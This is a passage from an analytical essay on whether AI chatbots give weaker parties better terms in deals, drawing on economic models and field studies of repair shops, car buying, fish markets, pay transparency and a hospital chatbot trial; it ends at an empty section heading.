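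Smaller developers can also build persuasive AI. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open model choose, at each step, the reply that another model predicted would be most persuasive, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They also thought AI could overtake even the best human persuaders because it can produce a lot of information quickly. A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reported that it had.

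Participants in the British experiments were paid to take a survey, and most people do not spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce because most people follow little political news and AI is more likely to reinforce their habits than change them. This is a good reason to doubt predictions of mass persuasion, but it applies less to a purchase or a dispute. A patient who asks whether to have an operation has started the conversation, wants an answer, and often has no firm opinion to defend.

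### The case that chatbots reduce slant

The philosopher Dan Williams argues that LLMs correct a slant people already get from other sources. In his March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, he contrasts LLMs with social media, which gave a large audience to people whom newspapers and broadcasters used to exclude. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes him as calling LLMs a "technocratising force" that shifts influence back towards experts.

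According to the news site Hvylya, Williams argues that social media platforms select posts for the reactions they get, which favours alarming and divisive ones, while AI companies build LLMs to be accurate and useful. An LLM can also go through the evidence with one person, answer her doubts and stay polite. In experiments, conversations with LLMs have persuaded people to give up conspiracy theories. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* describes an article that found some further support for Williams's view in data from a large American election survey.

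Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mostly on his own use of LLMs. He also accepts that society may end up with a narrower range of views and, as Hvylya reports, that experts are often biased and wrong. Matthews, whose argument Williams builds on, compares LLMs to American television news in the 1960s. At dinner time, 90% of the televisions in use showed one of three newscasts, which relied heavily on official sources. Viewers got a shared but limited picture of the world. In 1961, the head of CBS fired a journalist for siding with civil rights protesters.

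The argument is convincing as a comparison. A person who used to get health advice from viral videos will probably see a less slanted selection of facts from a chatbot. But this advantage depends on how providers make their money. A company that earns more when users stay longer, or when they buy what it recommends, has some of the incentives that Williams criticises in social media.

Expert opinion can also favor one side of a deal. Finance professors recommend cheap index funds, so a chatbot that repeats their view helps investors and hurts sellers of expensive funds. A patient can similarly use the general opinion of dentists to challenge one who wants to drill a healthy tooth. But if a whole profession benefits from a belief, such as that only its members can safely do a certain job, a chatbot that defers to expert opinion may pass that belief on.

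### When a second chatbot helps

One precaution is to ask more than one chatbot. Suppose the mattress buyers consult a second adviser, which also recommends the mattress to everyone it suits and to 3/7 of the rest, but asks the buyers a different question, so that its mistakes are independent of the first adviser's. Of the 30 unsuited buyers who got the first recommendation, about 13 will also get the second. The mattress then suits 30 of the 43 buyers who get both recommendations, or about 70%. If people buy only when both advisers recommend the mattress, they gain about 170 in total instead of nothing.

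If the second adviser also asks how they sleep, it recommends the mattress to the same 60 people, and they still gain nothing. Different questions don't help either if both advisers work for the mattress maker and expect buyers to consult the two of them. Each can then recommend the mattress to about 65% of the 70 unsuited buyers instead of 43%, so 30 of them will again get both recommendations.

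Comparing answers from different chatbots works best against a slant that only one provider has. Someone who suspects that Grok's instructions favour a political cause can put the same question to Claude, and someone who suspects a paid recommendation can try a chatbot that takes commission from a different company or takes none.

Comparing answers from different models is a poor way to detect a slant in the training text. GPT and Claude models both gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English, so comparing the two in Chinese would not have exposed the slant. Asking the same model in another language would have revealed more. Comparing models from different parts of the world may also help, since Buyl and colleagues found larger differences between them, but the user then has to decide which one to believe.

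A second chatbot doesn't help with a slant in the question if the user pastes the same words into both. In a small study by Leung and Urminsky, people who searched a second time stayed about as close to their original beliefs as people who searched once. But when the researchers had people search for "caffeine health benefits and risks", their views ended up between those of people who searched only for benefits and people who searched only for risks. A tenant who has asked three chatbots how to get her deposit back may therefore learn more by asking one of them how the landlord could justify keeping it.

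## The second premise: when knowledge changes the terms of a deal

Suppose the first premise holds fully for the tenant, so that her chatbot's answers are true and complete and she trusts them exactly as much as she should. The second premise is that her landlord then has less power over her. This depends mostly on how the landlord responds, but the best argument for the premise comes from a case in which nobody responds.

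### Deciding alone

A gardener has to decide each evening whether to cover her tomatoes. One frost forecast is right 90% of the time and another is right 70% of the time, on frosty and mild nights alike. If she reversed the better forecast on a random quarter of nights, it would be right

¾ × 90% + ¼ × 10% = 70%

of the time. She can therefore turn the better forecast into the worse one whenever she likes, so any plan she could follow with the worse forecast is also open to her with the better one. She can't lose by switching, whether a mistake costs her three tomatoes or a whole harvest.

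The statistician David Blackwell generalized this reasoning. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called one source of information more informative than a second if, in every possible decision, it allows every result that the second allows. He proved that this holds whenever the second source is a garbled version of the first, meaning that someone could produce it by adding random noise to the first, as the gardener did. He could then prove the converse only for questions with two possible answers, such as frost or no frost. The finished theorem, which *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates, covers the general case. The second source is a garbled version of the first exactly when every decision-maker who reasons correctly likes the first at least as much, whatever she believed beforehand and has to lose.

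The theorem does not rank every pair of sources. One medical test might catch every blood clot but raise many false alarms, while another raises none but misses a third of the clots. Neither is a garbled version of the other, so which is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The decision-maker also has to know how reliable her source is. The car buyer who put 95% trust in an adviser that was right 60% of the time was worse off for listening to it.

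More information can't hurt someone who decides alone, because she can ignore it. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) notes that it also can't hurt a player in a zero-sum game, where one side gains whatever the other loses. But most deals are not zero-sum. The customer and the repair shop, for example, both lose if they fail to agree. Outside zero-sum games, extra information can help or hurt the player who gets it.

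### When the other side reacts

Information can hurt the person who has it when other people know that she has it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of two competing firms. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two growers each decide how many crates of strawberries to bring to a market. The price of a crate is 12 minus the total number of crates. If neither can see what the other brings, each brings 4 crates, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

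Now suppose the second grower can see the first one's van before she loads her own. He knows this, so he loads 6 crates. Her best response is to bring 3, which makes the price 3, so he earns 18 and she earns 9. If she ignored what she saw and brought 4 as before, the price would be 2 and she would earn only 8. Seeing the van has cost her 7, even though she made the best use of the information. If he had believed that she wasn't looking, he would have brought 4.

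### What sets the price of a repair

A customer's washing machine has broken down. The repair is worth 300 to her and costs the shop 40, so a deal creates a gain of 260. If the two sides split the gain evenly, each gets 130 and the price is 170, halfway between the most she would pay and the least the shop would accept.

If she finds a rival who charges 80, she will no longer pay the first shop more than 80. The halfway point between 80 and 40 is 60. In general,

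price = ½ × (the most she would pay this shop + the least it would accept)

and anything that changes what either side could get elsewhere changes the price.

| Situation | Most she would pay | Least the shop would accept | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alternative | 300 | 40 | 170 |
| A rival charges 80 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| A rival charges 80, but using him costs her 50 in time and travel | 130 | 40 | 85 |
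| No rival, and another customer would pay the shop 150 for the same hour | 300 | 150 | 225 |

Learning that the shop's cost is 40 changes nothing in this model. The model assumes that both sides already know all the figures, and the price depends on what each would get without a deal. The customer may think 170 is outrageous for a job that costs 40, but if she refuses to pay it, she still has a broken washing machine. Learning the rival's price is more useful, because it lowers the price she pays by 110.

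An even split is only one possible outcome. A tougher shop might charge 300 to a customer with no alternative and match the rival's 80 for a customer who has one. The rival then saves her 220. So alternatives matter most to people who are worst at bargaining.

One customer's knowledge can also help another, but a well-informed minority can protect the rest only from small overcharges. Suppose the shop can't tell its customers apart and charges all 100 of them 170. If ten of them compare prices and go to the rival, the shop still earns 90 × 130, or 11,700. Cutting its price to 80 would keep all 100 customers but earn only 4,000. The shop would not cut its price until at least 70 customers compared prices. If it were charging 90, it would match the rival's price once more than a fifth of them did.

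### Knowing what is wrong

The model has so far ignored that repair shops usually know more about the fault than their customers do. Suppose the machine has a blocked pump, which costs the shop 40 to fix, but the shop says that the control board has failed and that replacing it costs 240. A customer who believes this thinks the total gain from a deal is only 60. Splitting that gain evenly gives a price of 270, which seems fair to her because she thinks each side gains 30, but the shop actually gains 230.

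If she knows that the pump is blocked, the shop can't use that false story, and the price goes back to 170. Knowing the fault saves her 100, but it doesn't get her below 170. It may also help her find the rival's price of 80, since she has to ask him about the right job. If she asked him the price of a new control board, he might say 260, and she would conclude that the first shop was honest.

A client gains little from a truthful diagnosis when the expert who gives it also sets the price. In *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (Hu and Lei, 2023), an expert posts prices and then diagnoses the client's problem. Suppose a minor problem would cost her 100 if left untreated, and a serious one 300. An expert she can trust completely will charge 100 for the minor treatment and 300 for the serious one, and will tell her truthfully which she needs. She gets the right treatment but gains nothing,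 because she pays as much as the problem would have cost her. Hu and Lei conclude that monitoring what experts tell clients generally does not help the clients as long as the experts control prices.

Clients can sometimes go to another expert, but a second opinion takes time and money. *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) models a market in which only some experts are honest and returning to the same expert is cheaper than finding a new one. In such a market, a dishonest mechanic may replace some wiring when the engine is at fault, because the owner will readily accept a cheap repair. When the car breaks down again, the owner returns and pays for the engine too.

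Xu and colleagues note that a customer's beliefs about her problem may come from looking it up online. In their model, she is not always better off when the problem is more likely to be minor. If serious problems are common and most experts are dishonest, she is wary of a cheap repair that might not work. As a minor problem becomes more likely, she accepts the cheap repair more readily, and dishonest experts exploit this. A chatbot that correctly tells her "it's probably just the wiring" could have the same effect. It would be more useful for the chatbot to tell her how to check.

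### When learning more makes things worse

In these repair examples, knowing more for certain about the fault never leaves the customer worse off. But in three well-known results, the side that learns more can end up worse off.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that information can prevent people from sharing a risk. Suppose one farmer harvests 200 sacks of corn in a wet year and 80 in a dry one, while her neighbour harvests the reverse. Wet and dry years are equally likely. If they agree in advance to split their combined harvest equally, each gets 140 sacks whatever the weather. But if a perfect forecast comes out before they agree, the farmer who is about to have a good year will refuse, and one will end up with 200 sacks and the other with 80, depending on the weather.

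Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, concluded that people who dislike risk would pay someone who knew the future to keep quiet until they had traded. The amount depends on how much they dislike risk. On the logarithmic scale in his example, an even chance of 200 or 80 sacks is worth √(200 × 80), or about 126 sacks for certain, so each farmer would give up about 14 sacks to stop the forecast. A forecast that came out after the agreement would do no harm, and one that came early enough for them to plant different crops might do more good than harm.

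Ely's insurance example, in which a perfect test left one person facing the whole 200,000 cost of treatment, works the same way. That outcome depends on both sides learning the test result. Hirshleifer also showed that someone who is the only one to learn the future can profit greatly at other people's expense. Someone who learns that she will soon need an operation might gain by buying insurance, but only if the insurer can't find out what she knows.

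In *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing* (Roesler and Szentes, 2017), a single seller names a price and the buyer can only take it or leave it. The product costs the seller nothing and is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 100 to the buyer (the paper uses 0 to 1). The seller knows how well informed the buyer is, but not what she has learned.

| What the buyer knows | Price | Her average gain | Seller's average profit |
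|---|---|---|---|
| Only that it is worth 50 on average | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Exactly what it is worth to her | 50 | 12.5 | 25 |
| The best possible partial knowledge | about 20 | about 30 | about 20 |

With no information, she will pay up to 50, so the seller charges 50. With full information, the seller still charges 50, but she buys only when the product is worth at least that much to her, which happens half the time. He could sell more often by charging 20, but he would earn only 16 on average instead of 25. He earns more by giving up the buyers who value the product least and charging the others a higher price.

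The best partial knowledge removes his reason for doing that. It gives the buyer a rough estimate of what the product is worth to her. All the possible estimates are at least 20, half are at least 40, and a quarter are at least 80. The seller then earns 20 on average whether he charges 20, 40 or 80, so he gains nothing by going above 20. At that price the buyer always buys, even when the product is really worth less than 20 to her. Her knowledge doesn't improve her decisions, so she gains only because it changes the price.

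The table also gives the second premise some support. Compared with no knowledge, full knowledge leaves the buyer much better off and halves the seller's profit. But a buyer who goes from the right partial knowledge to full knowledge loses more than half of her gain.

A real seller often can't tell how much a buyer has learned. In *Learning Before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2021), the buyer learns in private, at a small cost, before she hears the price. The price of 20 then can't last. A buyer who expected it would find out only whether the product was worth at least 20 to her. Buyers who learned that it was worth that much would value it at 60 on average, so the seller would charge 60. As the cost of learning approaches zero, the price in the same example approaches about 71.5 and the buyer's average gain falls to just over 4, about a third of what she would get if she simply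 knew the product's value.

Ravid and colleagues therefore warn that "possessing information might be significantly better than having cheap access to it". A chatbot's answer takes little effort to get, but the user still has to ask for it, read it and think about it. The warning applies most clearly where there is only one seller, since buyers who can go elsewhere do not have to accept 71.5.

Employers can also respond to what their workers know. Suppose a firm pays ten people 50,000 each. One of them has another job offer and asks for 4,000 more. Replacing her would cost the firm 15,000, so it gives her the raise if nobody else will find out. But if her nine colleagues will hear about it and demand the same, the raise costs 40,000, so the firm would rather lose her. She can work this out, so she has less reason to ask.

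Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency*, modeled this mechanism and tested the model on American state laws that protect workers' right to ask what their colleagues earn. In an earlier version of the study, Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson (2021) estimated that these laws lowered wages by about 2%, or $1,000 a year on a salary of $50,000. The effect was smaller where individual workers had little bargaining power. That fits the explanation, because a firm whose union agreement sets everyone's pay together has few individual raises to refuse.

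Pay also became more equal as it became more transparent, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency*, so the lower average may hide gains for some of the worst-paid workers. The harm comes from everyone knowing what others earn, since a worker who privately learns one colleague's pay can still use it to ask for more. If all ten workers get the same advice from a chatbot and act on it, the firm has to consider all ten requests when it responds to any one of them.

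### Four conditions

These results suggest when knowledge will help the weaker party to a deal:

1. The knowledge is relevant, in that it changes what she would do or what the other side can plausibly claim.
2. The counterparty believes that she has it.
3. She has somewhere else to go.
4. She can enforce her claims.

Hirshleifer's condition for relevance is that "information is of value only if it can affect action." The rival's price meets this condition, but the shop's cost does not, at least while the shop is honest about the fault. If the shop exaggerates its costs, knowing the real ones becomes relevant too.

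Belief matters because the shop responds to what it thinks the customer knows. A customer who invents a rival charging 80 will pay 60 if the shop believes her, but she gains nothing from the claim if it doesn't. If the rival is real but the shop thinks she is bluffing, the shop will hold out for 170, and she will leave and pay the rival 80. She still saves 90, so a real alternative is useful even when nobody believes she has one.

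Having an alternative can make up for being unable to enforce a claim, and the reverse is also true. A shopper rarely needs a court if there is another shop, and a worker who is owed wages can claim them even if she has no other employer to go to. Someone with neither protection is in the same position as the captain of the sinking ship.

Meeting all four conditions does not guarantee a gain. The worker with another job offer had relevant knowledge that her employer believed, but she still didn't get the raise. The conditions are most likely to produce a gain when the other party can make a concession to one person without making it to everyone.

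### A tenant, a patient and a job applicant

The tenant wants her deposit of 1,000 back after moving out, and the rule about wear and tear decides who is owed the money. Finding another landlord wouldn't help, because this one holds the deposit, so her bargaining position depends on whether she can enforce the rule. Suppose she has a 70% chance of winning in court and a case would cost each side 200. Suing is worth 0.7 × 1,000 − 200, or 500, to her on average, and would cost the landlord 700 + 200, or 900. Both sides do better by settling for something between 500 and 900, and splitting the difference evenly gives her 700.

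If she had not known the rule, she might have got nothing, so the knowledge is worth 700 to her. But if a case would cost her 800, suing would lose her 100 on average, and a landlord who realises this can ignore her letter, however well she argues. A cheap tribunal would then help her more than a better chatbot would. If she were still living in the flat and wanted a lower rent, she would have no claim to enforce unless the law limited rents. Knowing that similar flats cost less would help her only if one were free and she could afford to move.

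Whether knowledge helps a patient get better terms depends largely on whether she needs treatment. If a dentist wants to drill a healthy tooth, a patient who knows it is healthy can refuse and be no worse off. A patient who needs an operation and can reach only one surgeon may understand her condition just as well and still get no better terms. Enforcement seldom helps either of them, because a bad result does not prove bad treatment.

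Her doctor's beliefs about what she knows can help or hurt her. A doctor who thinks she would recognise an unnecessary treatment has less reason to suggest one. But advisers may also adjust what they reveal to what the listener already thinks. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) proves that learning some of the facts before hearing from a self-interested adviser can leave the listener worse off. This is a possibility shown in a model, and a patient with an honest doctor has little reason to worry about it.

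The job applicant has an offer from a firm that would pay up to 60,000 for her, and her only alternative is a job at 40,000. An even split of the difference gives her 50,000. She then learns that people with her skills usually earn 52,000. The firm doesn't have to pay that rate, so the figure matters only if she could get such a job. Suppose she is sure she could find one in two months. She would then earn about 43,300 over the first year, which is 3,300 more than her old alternative, and an even split now gives her about 51,700. If she can't wait two months because she has to pay rent next week, her salary stays at 50,000.

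A written offer of 52,000 from another firm would raise her salary to 56,000. The offer is worth much more to her than the same number in a chatbot's answer because she can take the job at once and can show the letter to an employer who doubts her.

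## Evidence on what happens when the weaker side is better informed

In the repair-shop model, a customer gains more from knowing a rival's price than from knowing what is wrong with her machine. *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, 2023) compared two similar kinds of knowledge in real computer repair shops in Germany. It measured what customers paid when they told the shop what they thought was wrong, and checked whether online reviews pointed to cheaper shops.

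### Telling the shop what is wrong

The researchers bought 12 identical refurbished laptops and pulled the memory modules slightly out of their slots, as can happen when a laptop is dropped. This makes the laptop beep and show a black screen. An online help page gives two possible causes for the beeps, the memory modules or the main board (the computer's central circuit board). A technician who opens the case sees the loose modules straight away and only has to push them back in. Nothing else was wrong with the laptops, so any other repair on a bill was either unnecessary or invented.

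Between November 2015 and July 2016, the researchers emailed shops in five cities to ask if they could bring in a laptop that no longer started after a fall. They then sent a second email, using one of five scripts assigned to the shops at random. A helper later dropped off the laptop and said as little as possible. The helpers did not know what the emails said, so the emails could not affect how they treated the shops.

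| What the second email added | Average bill (euros) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.21 |
| The owner suspects the memory modules (correct) | 44.85 |
| Go ahead if the repair costs less than 50 euros, otherwise get in touch | 47.09 |
| The owner suspects the main board (wrong) | 84.50 |
| Go ahead if the repair costs less than 200 euros, otherwise get in touch | 86.86 |

The averages cover 117 of the 119 shops, because the other two said they could not repair the laptop. One of the shops given a wrong diagnosis charged 450 euros. Without it, the average for that group falls to 67.10 euros, which is still 29 euros more than the average when owners suggested nothing. Bills were slightly higher with a correct diagnosis than with none, but the difference could easily be chance. Kerschbamer and colleagues saw no sign that a correct diagnosis saved owners money, though their experiment was too small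 to rule out a modest saving.

A wrong guess probably did not slow down honest technicians, although in principle it could have. In a later survey of 30 shops, 28 said that this fault was easy or very easy to find, and 26 said that a wrong guess would probably or certainly not make the repair take longer. The bills also suggest that some shops were dishonest. Shops that received the wrong diagnosis or the 200-euro limit listed unrelated repairs in 10 of 46 cases, at an average of 174 euros. The other shops did so in 5 of 71 cases, at an average of 74 euros.

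### Why a correct diagnosis did not lower the bill

A correct diagnosis can save customers money only if shops would otherwise overcharge, and some did. Most German repair shops charge a fee for finding the fault, which averaged 36.47 euros among the 62 shops whose fee the researchers could identify. Pushing the modules back in takes no extra time, so this fee is roughly a fair price for the whole job. Of the shops that received no diagnosis, 42% charged more than that, and the most expensive charged 96.25 euros.

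It probably failed because it was vague. "A problem with the memory modules" could mean that they are loose or broken, so a dishonest shop can agree with the customer and sell her new ones. Hall and colleagues (2019), whom Kerschbamer and colleagues cite, studied the effect of more exact knowledge. Some customers told the shop that they had no idea what was wrong, while others asked it to replace the particular part causing the problem. The shops charged the first group about 40% more.

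An even more exact diagnosis, that the modules were only loose, would have let the owner push them back in herself. She would have saved the whole bill without having to persuade anyone. A chatbot today could probably help many owners do this by asking what happened before the screen went black and explaining how to open the case.

An owner who does go to the shop can't tell whether her chatbot's diagnosis is right. Suppose a correct diagnosis has no effect on the bill and a wrong one adds 29 euros. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, mentioning its diagnosis costs her an average of 0.2 × 29, or 5.80 euros. At 95%, it costs her 1.45 euros. A more accurate chatbot reduces this loss but never turns it into a gain, because a correct diagnosis didn't lower the bill in this experiment.

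The results of Kerschbamer and colleagues support their conclusion that customers should keep superficial knowledge to themselves, but not their suggestion that authorities should avoid giving people such knowledge. The shops responded to what the owner said, so an owner who had read the same web page and kept quiet would have paid no more than anyone else, and could have questioned a bill that listed a new main board. The researchers accept that a correct guess might be useful when a fault is harder to find.

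The 50-euro limit failed for a different reason. About a third of the shops charged more than 50 euros anyway, and whenever a shop called to ask about a higher price, the customer agreed to it. The limit sounded like a threat to go elsewhere, but the customer never did. The same happened in an experiment with desktop computers and a more expensive fault, where repairs cost an average of 189 euros without a limit and 221 euros with a limit of 100 euros.

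Just mentioning a second opinion was similarly ineffective. Bindra and colleagues (2021) had customers tell German repair shops that another expert had already looked at the computer. This neither lowered the price nor made a successful repair more likely, perhaps because the shops assumed that someone who had already made two trips was unlikely to make a third. In the Swiss experiment with 180 dentists, some patients said they had sent their X-ray to an internet platform and were waiting for an opinion. Dentists recommended unnecessary treatment to them only slightly less often, and the difference was not statistically significant.

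### Choosing a better shop

Online reviews may help customers find an honest repair shop, even though reviewers can't tell whether they needed the repair. After the first experiment, Kerschbamer and colleagues noticed that shops with more negative reviews had charged more. They tested this again in Berlin in 2017, with the same loose modules and no diagnosis from the customer. They sent a laptop to all 58 shops they found there with at least three online reviews. The better-rated half charged 43.48 euros on average, and the worse-rated half charged 59.52 euros. All the shops repaired the laptop.

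The reviews mostly described things that customers can judge. Comments about unfriendly staff and failed repairs were among those that best explained a shop's rating, while comments about price mattered less. Shops that visibly treated customers well also tended to do less hidden overcharging. In the first experiment, the badly rated shops also took the most advantage of a wrong diagnosis or a high price limit.

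A customer can use a rating before she deals with anyone. She doesn't have to convince the technician that she knows something, and he can't respond by changing what he tells her. The rating improves her outside option by leading her to a different technician, whereas a vague diagnosis leaves her with the same technician and the same alternatives.

The evidence for ratings is weaker in one respect than the evidence about diagnoses, because the researchers could assign emails to shops at random but could not assign ratings. With only 58 shops, the difference just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. If well-rated shops are cheaper, though, a customer can save money by choosing one without knowing why.

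Fake reviews are a bigger problem. The review site Yelp uses software to recommend reviews that it classifies as reliable, and it recommended only 241 of the 1,066 reviews of the Berlin shops. Shops with more positive reviews in the recommended group charged less, but shops with more positive reviews in the other group charged more. A chatbot that searches the web for a good repair shop may find both kinds of reviews. If it does not separate them, it could send a customer to a shop that wrote its own positive reviews.

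### Car buyers who did not have to bargain in person

Early online car-buying services told buyers what the dealer had paid for a car and put them in touch with dealers they had never met. In the United States, buyers from ethnic minorities tend to pay more than white buyers for new cars. In *Consumer Information and Discrimination*, Zettelmeyer, Scott Morton and Silva-Risso (2003) found that minority buyers who used these services paid nearly the same prices as white buyers with similar incomes, education and neighbourhoods. They concluded that the internet is particularly useful to people whose characteristics put them at a disadvantage in negotiations.

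They give two explanations. The internet makes it easier for buyers to look up prices, and it hides clues that a salesman could use to guess how much a buyer is willing to pay. If the second explanation is right, some of the gain came from the stronger party knowing less, and even a well-informed buyer could lose that part by walking into the showroom.

*How the Internet Lowers Prices* (Zettelmeyer, Scott Morton and Silva-Risso, 2006) matched car buyers' survey answers with records of what they paid. The internet lowered prices by letting buyers learn the dealer's invoice price, which is roughly what the dealer pays the manufacturer, and through buying services that referred them to dealers who charged less. Together these lowered the price by 1.5%, which was 22% of the dealer's average gross profit on a car. On a $25,000 car, the buyer would save $375 out of a gross profit of about $1,700.

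Buyers who disliked bargaining paid 1.5% less if they had collected information about the car, but those who enjoyed bargaining saved nothing by doing so. Keen bargainers may learn how low a dealer will go by haggling, while others can look up the figure online and ask for a price near it. Buyers chose whether to do this research, so those who did may also have differed in other ways from those who did not.

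In the repair-shop model, knowing the shop's cost was worthless, but the model assumed that both sides already knew all the figures. A car buyer usually doesn't know what price another dealer would accept. If dealers pay the manufacturer similar amounts for the same car, she can estimate that price from one dealer's invoice. Knowing the dealer's cost therefore helps her mainly because she could buy from someone else.

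### Fishermen who could sell at another beach

The best-known field study of price information comes from the coast of Kerala, in southern India. Fishermen there could usually visit only one market a day, because the beach markets closed at about eight in the morning and fuel was expensive. While at sea, they could not find out what buyers were paying elsewhere, so they sold at their home beach. On 14 January 1997, 11 fishermen at Badagara found no buyers and dumped their catch in the sea. At two other beaches within 15 kilometres, where the price was nearly 10 rupees a kilogram, 27 buyers were about to leave without any fish. In *The Digital Provide*, Jensen (2007) calculated that a boat arriving at Badagara that morning gave up as much as 3,400 rupees in profit, while the fuel to reach one of those beaches cost about 205 rupees.

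Mobile phone service reached the coast in stages between 1997 and 2000, and the signal extended 20 to 25 kilometres out to sea. Jensen surveyed 300 fishing units at 15 beaches every week from 1996 to 2001. The table shows the average gap, in rupees per kilogram, between the highest and lowest prices within each of three regions on the same morning.

| | No phones | Phones in region 1 | Phones in regions 1 and 2 | Phones in all three |
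|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 7.60 | 1.86 | 1.32 | 1.22 |
| Region 2 | 8.19 | 7.30 | 1.79 | 1.57 |
| Region 3 | 8.24 | 7.27 | 7.60 | 2.56 |

The gap shrank in each region when phones arrived there and changed little in regions still without them. When region 1 got phones, for example, its gap fell by 5.74 rupees, while the gaps in the other two fell by about 0.93. The difference, about 4.8 rupees, is an estimate of the phones' effect. A coast-wide change, such as a new fisheries policy, would have changed the gaps in all three regions at once.

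The phones affected prices because fishermen changed where they sold. Before phones, all of them sold near home, but afterwards 30 to 40% sold elsewhere on an average day, often after calling several buyers from the boat. The share of fishermen unable to sell their catch on an average day fell from between 5 and 8% to zero. Fishermen's profits rose by 8%, and consumers paid 4% less.

Buyers and fishermen both gained, so this was not mainly a transfer from buyers to fishermen. Much of the benefit came from selling fish that would otherwise have been thrown away. Fishermen without phones also gained, because boats with phones went elsewhere on days when the local catch was large. The study therefore gives strong evidence that price information can make a market work better, but weaker evidence that it shifts power between the two sides.

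Jensen noted that the phones would have had less effect if fishermen had to sell to a particular buyer because they owed him money, but the fishermen he studied reported no such restrictions. Srinivasan and Burrell investigated why in *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists* (2015). They spent three months in the region in 2012 and carried out 80 formal interviews with fishers, traders, auctioneers and others.

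Srinivasan and Burrell found that buyers had once had much more control over fishers. Government-run and fisher-run societies then invested in fishing equipment and organised auctions on the beaches. These and other changes to how fishers obtained credit left them free to sell at different markets. Srinivasan and Burrell did not dispute that phones made the markets more efficient, but they argued that fishers could use phones in this way because earlier reforms had freed them to do so. They also found that only some people in the trade needed price information to decide where to sell. Many valued their phones more for keeping up relationships and getting help in an emergency.

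### Farmers who could not reach other buyers

Potato farmers in West Bengal, in eastern India, did not have that freedom. They had no direct access to wholesale markets, so they sold to local middlemen, who resold the potatoes there. They also did not know the wholesale prices. When Mitra and colleagues (2018) gave these prices to farmers in randomly chosen villages, the farmers on average sold about as much as before and received about the same price.

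The information did make the prices that informed farmers received follow the wholesale price more closely, rising more when it was high and falling more when it was low. This is what one would expect if a farmer's only alternative is a middleman in another village. When the wholesale price is high, she knows that the other middleman might pay more and can use this to bargain, but when it is low, her own middleman can point to the same figures and offer less. To gain on average, she would have needed a way to sell at the wholesale market herself.

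The farmers and the fishermen both learned accurate prices. The fishermen could take their boats to a better market, but the farmers could not enter the market whose prices they had learned.

### Patients who could refuse a prescription

Knowing what is wrong can be enough to help the weaker side when the right response is to do nothing. Currie, Lin and Zhang (2011) sent pairs of people posing as patients to the same doctors in China with identical flu-like complaints. One person in each pair asked a question that showed some knowledge of when antibiotics are appropriate, and the other only described the symptoms. Doctors prescribed antibiotics less often to those who asked the question, and those patients' drugs cost less.

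The patients, like the laptop's owner, told an expert something they could have read online, but the result was the opposite. The patients' information was more exact: knowing that a cold does not need antibiotics rules out the product, while a shop can still sell a repair to someone who knows that the memory modules are at fault. The patients could also refuse the drug without losing anything, whereas the laptop's owner still needed someone to repair it.

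Doctors told the better-informed patients more about side effects, but their interactions with these patients were worse in other ways. Someone posing as a patient can ignore this, but a person with a long-term illness has to go back to the same doctor and may decide it is safer not to ask.

### A chatbot that talks to the patient first

The evidence so far predates chatbots like ChatGPT. The studies of Mezzi's investors and of household spending show that advice from an LLM can change real decisions, but no counterparty had to agree to those decisions. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot with patients who faced an expert. The trial took place at two large hospitals in western China, where patients often see a specialist without first seeing a general practitioner.

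The chatbot asked patients about their symptoms and medical history for about three and a half minutes. It then wrote the specialist a report listing possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers randomly assigned patients to use it alone, with help from staff, or not at all, and analysed the results for 2,069 of them. These patients saw 111 specialists in 24 fields.

| | Chatbot, used alone | No chatbot |
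|---|---|---|
| Length of the consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Ease of communication, rated by patients out of 5 | 3.99 | 3.44 |
| Doctor's attentiveness, rated by patients out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.36 |
| Usefulness of the report, rated by doctors out of 5 | 3.69 | 1.73 |

Consultations were 28.7% shorter, and patients still found it easier to talk to the doctor. Help from staff made no significant difference. The ratings probably overstate the benefit somewhat, because patients knew whether they had used the chatbot and may have wanted to be positive about it. The doctors' comparison also made it easy for the chatbot to do better, since the report for patients who didn't use it gave only their age and sex.

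The trial did not measure who decided on the treatment. A patient who found the doctor easier to talk to may have asked about alternatives and chosen between them, or she may have agreed more comfortably to whatever the doctor proposed. The researchers could have investigated this by recording, for instance, how often patients questioned a recommendation and how often the plan changed as a result.

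Tao and colleagues also checked whether doctors simply copied the AI's suggestions. A program used to identify, from the doctors' notes, which patients had used the chatbot did little better than chance, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. It is reassuring that doctors apparently did not copy the suggestions, but these results also provide no evidence that better-prepared patients obtained different treatment.

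It would be surprising if they had, because the chatbot mostly collected facts from the patient and passed them to the doctor, who already knew more about medicine and now knew more about the patient too. That can be very good for the patient's health, but it doesn't test the second premise.

Doctors in the trial also saw about 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar doctors who did not take part. This comparison was not randomised, and doctors have some control over their pace. If the difference is real, the hospital used much of the time saved to see more people. That may be the best use of the time in a crowded hospital, but it did not give patients longer to discuss their options.

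### Success stories and measured results

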